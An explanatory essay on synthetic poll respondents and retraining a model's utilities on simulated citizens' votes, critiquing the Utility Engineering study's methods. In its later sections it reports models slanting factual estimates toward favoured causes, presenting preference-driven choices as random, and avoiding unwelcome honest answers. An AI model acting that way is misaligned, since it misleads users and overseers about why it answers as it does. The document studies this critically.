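A forecast of the city's next poll needs only the share of residents who hold each opinion, so the model that does worst on total variation in the first table could be the most convenient. If it correctly reports that residents split 60/30/10, a single essay contains the whole forecast, while the sampling model needs about 2,500 essays to reduce the average noise to 0.01. Post-trained models also tend to be better at estimating shares than at emulating individual respondents.

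Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes polls used as forecasts from polls used as measurements. Predicting an election doesn't require talking to voters, because the count eventually shows whether the method worked. A poll that measures what people think today is harder to replace, because no later count will reveal the true figure. An accurate forecast of the car poll would tell the council the likely result, but only asking residents could reliably show that opinion had just shifted.

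Synthetic respondents have a modest record even as forecasters. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data for 14 races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of ordinary polls on the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison is also a hard one for synthetic data, because a polling average combines many surveys.

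Generating more respondents doesn't close the gap. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), another Verasight report, found that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had been random noise, ten times as many respondents would have cut it to about 2.2 points. One of the systems tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often, where a new poll would be most informative.

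Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the errors are also especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A forecast could still get the national figure roughly right if mistakes about different groups cancel out.

Getting the same forecast from a model twice is also weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and AI. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. The model that always argues for permanent closure is an extreme case, since it would get a distance of 0.40 every week.

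### Testing the wording of a question

A pollster who is still drafting the car question needs to find answers that the options leave out, such as closing the centre to everyone except delivery vans. For this, the range of views matters more than how many people hold each one. It would take 299 sampled essays to have a 95% chance of seeing a view held by 1% of residents at least once, but a single essay that surveys the positions well could include it. If that essay also lists a view that nobody holds, the pollster wastes an option on the questionnaire, which does little harm at the drafting stage.

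A model can be useful for comparing two wordings of a question even if its shares for each are far from the true ones, provided the error is the same for both. Suppose "close the centre to cars" gets 60% support and "ban cars from the centre" gets 55%. A researcher would need about 1,500 sampled essays for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters avoids this sampling noise, but the result is useful only if the model reacts to the change of wording as residents would.

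*Answering the persona, not the person* lists testing question wording among the uses that may suit synthetic respondents. Its experiments don't test this directly, since they used one wording for each question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also separate uses by what the data must get right. A pilot study needs the correct direction of an effect, calculating how many people to recruit needs its correct size, and replacing human respondents needs every property to be correct at once, including how answers to different questions are related.

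Their results suggest some caution even about pilots. They tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude affects another through a third, that were not detectable in the human data. Four of them were statistically significant in the synthetic data. A simple program could also distinguish each model's answers from the employees' almost perfectly. A pollster can tolerate both faults when using a model to improve a draft, because residents will answer the final version, but a council can't if it publishes the synthetic answers in place of residents' own.

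## What counts as success when a group's votes set a model's target utilities

A council could also use a model to make decisions. A model that manages a transport budget, for example, may have to choose between a tram line and a car park when nobody is there to ask. Its own choices then have to follow the residents' votes, which takes more than predicting how they would vote. Training a model to choose this way is called utility control.

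Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that, in any pair, the preferred outcome has the higher number. They exist if the chooser can compare every pair of outcomes and the choices never form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. For a language model, "prefers" here means only "tends to choose".

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Utilities described the larger models' choices well. In the conference version, GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most models also had similar preferences about American policies, which fits earlier reports that models lean left. The researchers then tried to replace one model's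 preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who discuss a public question and recommend an answer.

### From census records to a retrained model

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, simulated all the citizens who voted. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, each giving a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability. The model received each profile and chose between two outcomes as that person. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the training target was 4/6, or 67%.

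The full set of votes covered 12,746 pairs of outcomes, about 18% of the possible pairs among the 373 outcomes used. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of these pairs and kept 2,550 for testing. The main part of the loss was the cross-entropy used in survey training, applied to the letters A and B. The other part, meant to protect the model's general abilities, penalised changes in the numbers the model computes internally on prompts from a general set of instructions. The loss contains no utilities, so the target utilities are only those that the vote shares imply.

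The model agreed with the majority of the simulated citizens on 73.2% of the test pairs before training and 90.6% afterwards. In a plot of policy preferences, the retrained model was also apart from the cluster of other models. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a visible reduction in political bias.

The training used vote shares, but the test measured only whether the model favored the majority's choice. If four of the six voters chose the tram, a model that chooses it 51% of the time gets the same score as one that chooses it 99% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned which outcome usually wins, but weak evidence that it learned how large the majority was.

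The test pairs were new to the model, but most of the outcomes in them had appeared in training. Each outcome appeared in 68 pairs on average, so a model that learned a rough ranking of the 373 outcomes from the training pairs could do well on the rest. Learning such a ranking is still useful, since utilities are supposed to provide one, but a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model would choose between outcomes it had never seen in training.

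Six votes are also a very small sample. If 60% of the simulated population prefers one outcome, six voters give it a majority 54% of the time, split evenly 28% of the time and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. So some of the test's "correct" answers are probably wrong even about the simulated population.

The simulated voters are a bigger problem. A profile's party didn't depend on anything else in it, so a farmer in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a teacher in Vermont. The instructions also told simulated Democrats "do not assume far left ideologies" but told simulated Republicans "do not assume moderate ideologies". This difference may have been meant to offset the voting model's own leanings, but it could also account for part of the reduction in bias. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that language models stood in for human participants and call the experiment a proof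 of concept.

Mazeika and colleagues justify using an assembly partly on the grounds that real assemblies are designed to reach a balanced consensus. But their simulated citizens never talked to each other, and the method counts their separate votes, so the result is closer to an opinion poll than to the consensus statements Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write.

### From a vote share to a utility gap

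A chooser with fixed utilities would pick the same outcome every time, but people and models don't. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average. Outcome A has an average utility μA and a standard deviation σA, and outcome B has μB and σB. On each occasion, the model draws a value for each outcome from its own bell curve and chooses the outcome with the higher value. The chance of choosing A is

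P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number.

Suppose the city votes between only two options: closing the centre to cars permanently or leaving it open. The 60% who want permanent closure vote for it, as do a third of the 30% who prefer weekend closure, so closure wins by 70% to 30%. Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, so a 70% share corresponds to a standardized gap of about 0.52. If both standard deviations are 1, the average utilities differ by about 0.74.

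Six voters can't produce a share of 70%. The nearest shares they can produce are 67%, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.43, and 83%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.97. If all six agree, no finite gap is large enough. With true support of 70%, all six would agree about 12% of the time.

A standardized gap also measures agreement rather than importance, because a vote records which outcome each person prefers but not how strongly. If 99% of residents would rather receive €20 than €10, the gap is 2.33, more than four times the gap for closing the centre, even though residents may care less about €10 than about their streets. Similarly, the vote of someone who would lose their livelihood counts no more than the vote of someone in the majority who mildly prefers quiet.

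### A divided group or an undecided agent

Like the shares in the city's poll, the 70% could come from either a group of residents with firm, opposed views or a single agent with a weak, noisy preference. The formula gives a standardized gap of 0.52 in both cases.

| Position on the essay | A divided group with firm views | One agent with a weak, noisy preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modal view | A confident case for closure | A cautious case for closure |
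| Sampled view | A confident essay, for closure seven times in ten and for open roads three times in ten | A hesitant essay, usually leaning towards closure |
| Survey of positions | Two camps and their reasons | The considerations on each side of a close call |

Utility control starts with votes, which fit the left-hand column, but researchers then describe the resulting model in the terms of the right-hand column. This is harmless if you only want to know which option the model will choose most often. But it loses the information an essay needs most, which is whether some people firmly disagree.

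The same ambiguity affects how researchers interpret an even split. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it always chose the option labelled A, even when they swapped the two. Each outcome therefore gets 50% when averaged over both orders. They interpret this as indifference, and the evidence is fairly good, because GPT-4o consistently chose the money when it was $10,000 and the car when the money was $1,000. Treating such answers as even splits also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

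However, a model retrained on votes can also reach 50% when the voters are evenly split. If three simulated citizens firmly want a carbon tax and three firmly oppose it, the training target is 50%. A researcher who then measured the retrained model's utilities would call it indifferent to the tax, although none of the six voters was. An essay saying that either policy would be fine would not represent any of them.

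Mazeika and colleagues use a related measure with the same weakness. They measure how complete a model's preferences are by the probability that it chooses its preferred outcome in a pair, averaged over many pairs. GPT-4o averages about 90%. A model that matched a group split 70/30 on every pair would average only 70%, so representing the group better would make it look less decisive.

Asking real residents each question more than once would help to tell the two apart. Doing the same with simulated citizens would also help, but only for the simulated citizens themselves. A language model given the same profile tends to repeat its answers, so it could easily make real people's opinions look firmer than they are.

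### The free-choice test

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models follow their utilities when they answer in their own words. For example, they asked which one painting a model would rescue if the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum caught fire. They then counted how often a model named the option with the highest utility. This rate rose with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models they tested.

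The test presupposes a single agent with one best answer, so any score below 100% counts as a lapse. A model that has learned to represent the residents, and faithfully samples between closure and open roads in its free answers, would name closure, the outcome with the higher utility, 70% of the time. It would score 70% and seem to fall short, even though it made no mistakes. A model that always named closure would score 100%, and one that declined to choose and set out both opinions would score 0%.

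The perfect sampler can do much worse when there are more than two options. In the poll that split 40/25/35 between permanent closure, weekend closure and open roads, weekend closure could beat permanent closure in a straight vote. It would also beat open roads, by 65 to 35, if those who want permanent closure prefer weekend closure to open roads. A model trained on these votes would give weekend closure the highest utility. The perfect sampler, drawing from residents' first choices, would name weekend closure only 25% of the time and so score 25%.

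This example also shows that training on votes between pairs can change what "the group's view" means. Permanent closure is the most common view in the poll, but the highest utility goes to weekend closure, the compromise that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. Permanent closure is the better choice if the essay is meant to match as many residents as possible, and weekend closure is better if the essay's position is meant to be one that a majority prefers to each alternative.

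After utility control, the retrained Llama model's score on the free-choice test fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues consider the score mostly preserved and suggest that the model still uses its utilities. Three other explanations also fit these figures. The training may have weakened the link between the letters the model picks and what it writes. It may have made the model sample more, which would lower the score without being a fault. Or it may have had little effect on these questions. If the model's favourite painting was the same before and after training, its score would stay about the same even if the new preferences had no effect on what it writes.

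A better test would use only questions where training changed the highest-utility option, and count how often the free answers changed with it. If the goal is for the model to sample its answers, the researchers would also have to compare each option's share of the free answers with the share of the group that ranks it first, which can't be determined from votes on pairs.

Even before training, this model named its highest-utility option in little more than a third of its open-ended answers. A small model's choices between A and B are therefore a poor guide to the single opinion it will give when the prompt lists no options.

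### Votes that no utilities can reproduce

Some sets of votes can't be turned into utilities at all. Suppose three residents rank permanent closure (A), weekend closure (B) and open roads (C):

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. Resident three, for instance, wants the roads open but would rather the city close them fully than only on certain days, because nobody will remember which days those are. Yet the majority preferences form a cycle, since two of the three residents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

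To reproduce these majorities, μA would have to be higher than μB, μB higher than μC, and μC higher than μA, which is impossible. Adjusting the standard deviations doesn't help, because the Thurstonian formula always gives the outcome with the higher average more than a 50% chance of winning. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair instead of the actual 67/33. The fitted utilities therefore show no preference among the outcomes, even though each person in the group has clear preferences.

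The language model isn't bound by these limits, because each pair is a separate prompt. It can learn to choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, and doing so minimises its loss. No set of utilities can then describe the choices of a model that represents the three residents perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues treat such cycles as a failure of coherence and found them in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models. So the two aims of utility control, matching the group's votes and giving the model coherent utilities, can conflict even when the training works perfectly.

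How often majority votes form a cycle depends on the group. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so if every ranking were equally likely, there would be a cycle about 6% of the time. Real opinions usually have more structure, which makes cycles rarer. But the simulated assembly can also create cycles, because the researchers drew new voters for each pair. One panel can narrowly prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, even if the population as a whole has no cycle.

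The cycle causes the most trouble for an essay that gives the modal view, because no first choice is more common than another. Whichever policy the essay defends, two thirds of the residents prefer the same alternative to it. Sampling a view avoids this problem. A third of the sampled essays argue for each policy, and each essay can give one resident's complete ranking. A survey of positions can describe the three rankings and explain that every policy loses to another, which is probably the most useful thing for the council to know. To give one resident's complete ranking or describe all three, the model needs data on whole rankings, which separate votes on pairs don't supply.

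### Whether utilities carry over into writing

Even if a model's choices between A and B fit a set of utilities perfectly, those utilities may not influence its behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from various countries. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices.

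They then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its essay won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged which of the two essays was better without seeing the promised outcome.

If the models worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly, the essays with the better prize should have won clearly more than half the time.

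| Comparison | Wins across all four tasks | Wins for essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% |
| Prize that would fund something harmful against no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% |

The prizes made no detectable difference, even when the differences in utility were larger or the models could reason before writing an essay. The other comparisons make this result more convincing because they show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that a model is motivated by those outcomes. They didn't test the strongest models, so the conclusion may not hold for those.

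The study measured the quality of the essays, not which side they took. A model might not try harder on an essay that would save a thousand lives, yet still argue consistently for the policies it ranks highest. The result shows that a good fit between utilities and choices can't replace testing the essays, but it doesn't show that utility control would leave a model's stance unchanged.

Other evidence suggests that preferences influence what models recommend more than how well they work. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. An opinion essay is much more like donation advice than like a translation. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models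 also showed clear preferences when they had to carry out the tasks they chose. One of the strongest was for avoiding questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

A model's preferences can also affect its answer without the model saying so. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for factual estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that an estimate above some threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models' estimates moved in the direction that helped the cause. If retrained utilities worked the same way, a model that ranked closure highly might give a more optimistic estimate of what happens to shops, even in an essay meant to present both sides fairly. In a smaller exploratory test, models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is some evidence that preferences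 can affect effort.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity that matched their stated preferences, and they mostly presented the choice as random. Giving them a clock they could use to make a truly random choice didn't remove the bias. A model asked to write an essay as a random resident may likewise pick too many residents whose views match its stated preferences, so it is safer to have an ordinary program pick the resident.

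The kind of text a model is writing can change its preferences too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured utilities again, with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked the models the bare question, and also had them reason about each choice as part of writing a school essay, a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

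These models hadn't gone through utility control, and they still ended by choosing A or B. Even so, the finding is a problem for a method that trains only on bare questions. A model could match the assembly when a researcher asks which outcome it prefers, but rank the same policies differently when a student asks for an essay. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, the wording or the option labels, or put unrelated software logs before the question, but none of those changes altered the kind of writing the model had to do.

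The loss used in utility control may widen the gap. One term keeps the model's internal activations close to their original values on general instructions. A request for an essay is a general instruction, so this term pushes the model to respond much as it did before training. This preserves its grammar and knowledge, but it could also preserve its old opinions. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

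*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in strategic games. When models answered questions designed to measure their preferences, they gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their moves in the games implied.

### Later methods for steering choices

Two later methods define success differently from Mazeika and colleagues. *Where Paths Split* (2026) presents a method for steering how often a model answers moral dilemmas by weighing total benefit (a utilitarian answer) rather than duties. The user sets a level, and the method succeeds if the model's tendency matches it. A Llama model followed the setting most closely. A model set to 70% that gives utilitarian answers 98% of the time fails by this standard, but it would pass a test of whether it agrees with the majority. The standard suits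 the sampled view, though moral dilemmas are very different from essays about a city centre.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) adjusts a model's scores for the letters A and B towards the likely choice of a country's population, without changing the model itself. The correction comes from a panel of personas based on World Values Survey data. Under a simple model of the panel, the more the personas disagree, the smaller the share of the correction that is best to apply.

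This makes sense if disagreement means that the panel is an unreliable guide to a single national preference, but less sense if the country really is divided. The model would then stay closest to its earlier choices on the most divisive questions, so its developer's training would have the most influence on those questions.

### The essay each position would want

The modal view fits utility control most naturally. The essay would argue for the outcome with the highest utility, and the free-choice test would measure success correctly. The view's defenders can add that a model with utilities is meant to act, and that actions need to be consistent. If a model managing traffic followed a randomly chosen resident's view for each decision, it might close the centre on Monday and reopen it on Tuesday. This is a good reason for the model to make a single, stable choice about traffic, but a weaker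 reason for it to take a single stance in essays, because essays that disagree don't interfere with each other.

The retrained model is of little use to someone who wants essays sampled from individual voters' views, because its utilities merge the voters into one agent. If the voters are simulated citizens, a developer could skip the training, draw one profile and have the model that cast the votes write the essay as that person. The simulated person would have a complete set of opinions, but the essay would also have the faults of synthetic respondents, such as being too typical of the profile.

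For an essay that surveys the group's positions, the vote counts are more useful than the utilities. They show that four of six voters chose the tram, which a writer couldn't work out from a utility gap of 0.43. The essay would also need the voters' reasons, which the researchers could have collected by asking each simulated citizen to explain its vote.

A developer can use different rules for a model's actions and its essays. A model could follow the majority when it makes a decision and still explain the minority's case when a user asks for it. Dierking and colleagues found that a model can keep a trained default and recover much of its ability to follow the opposite value on request. Success would then require passing both a test of the model's choices and a test of its essays.

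The model should be accurate about where its opinion comes from, whichever essay it writes. A model trained on a real vote could truthfully write that most residents want the centre closed. No Americans voted before Mazeika and colleagues retrained their model, so it could not truthfully write that most Americans agree with it.
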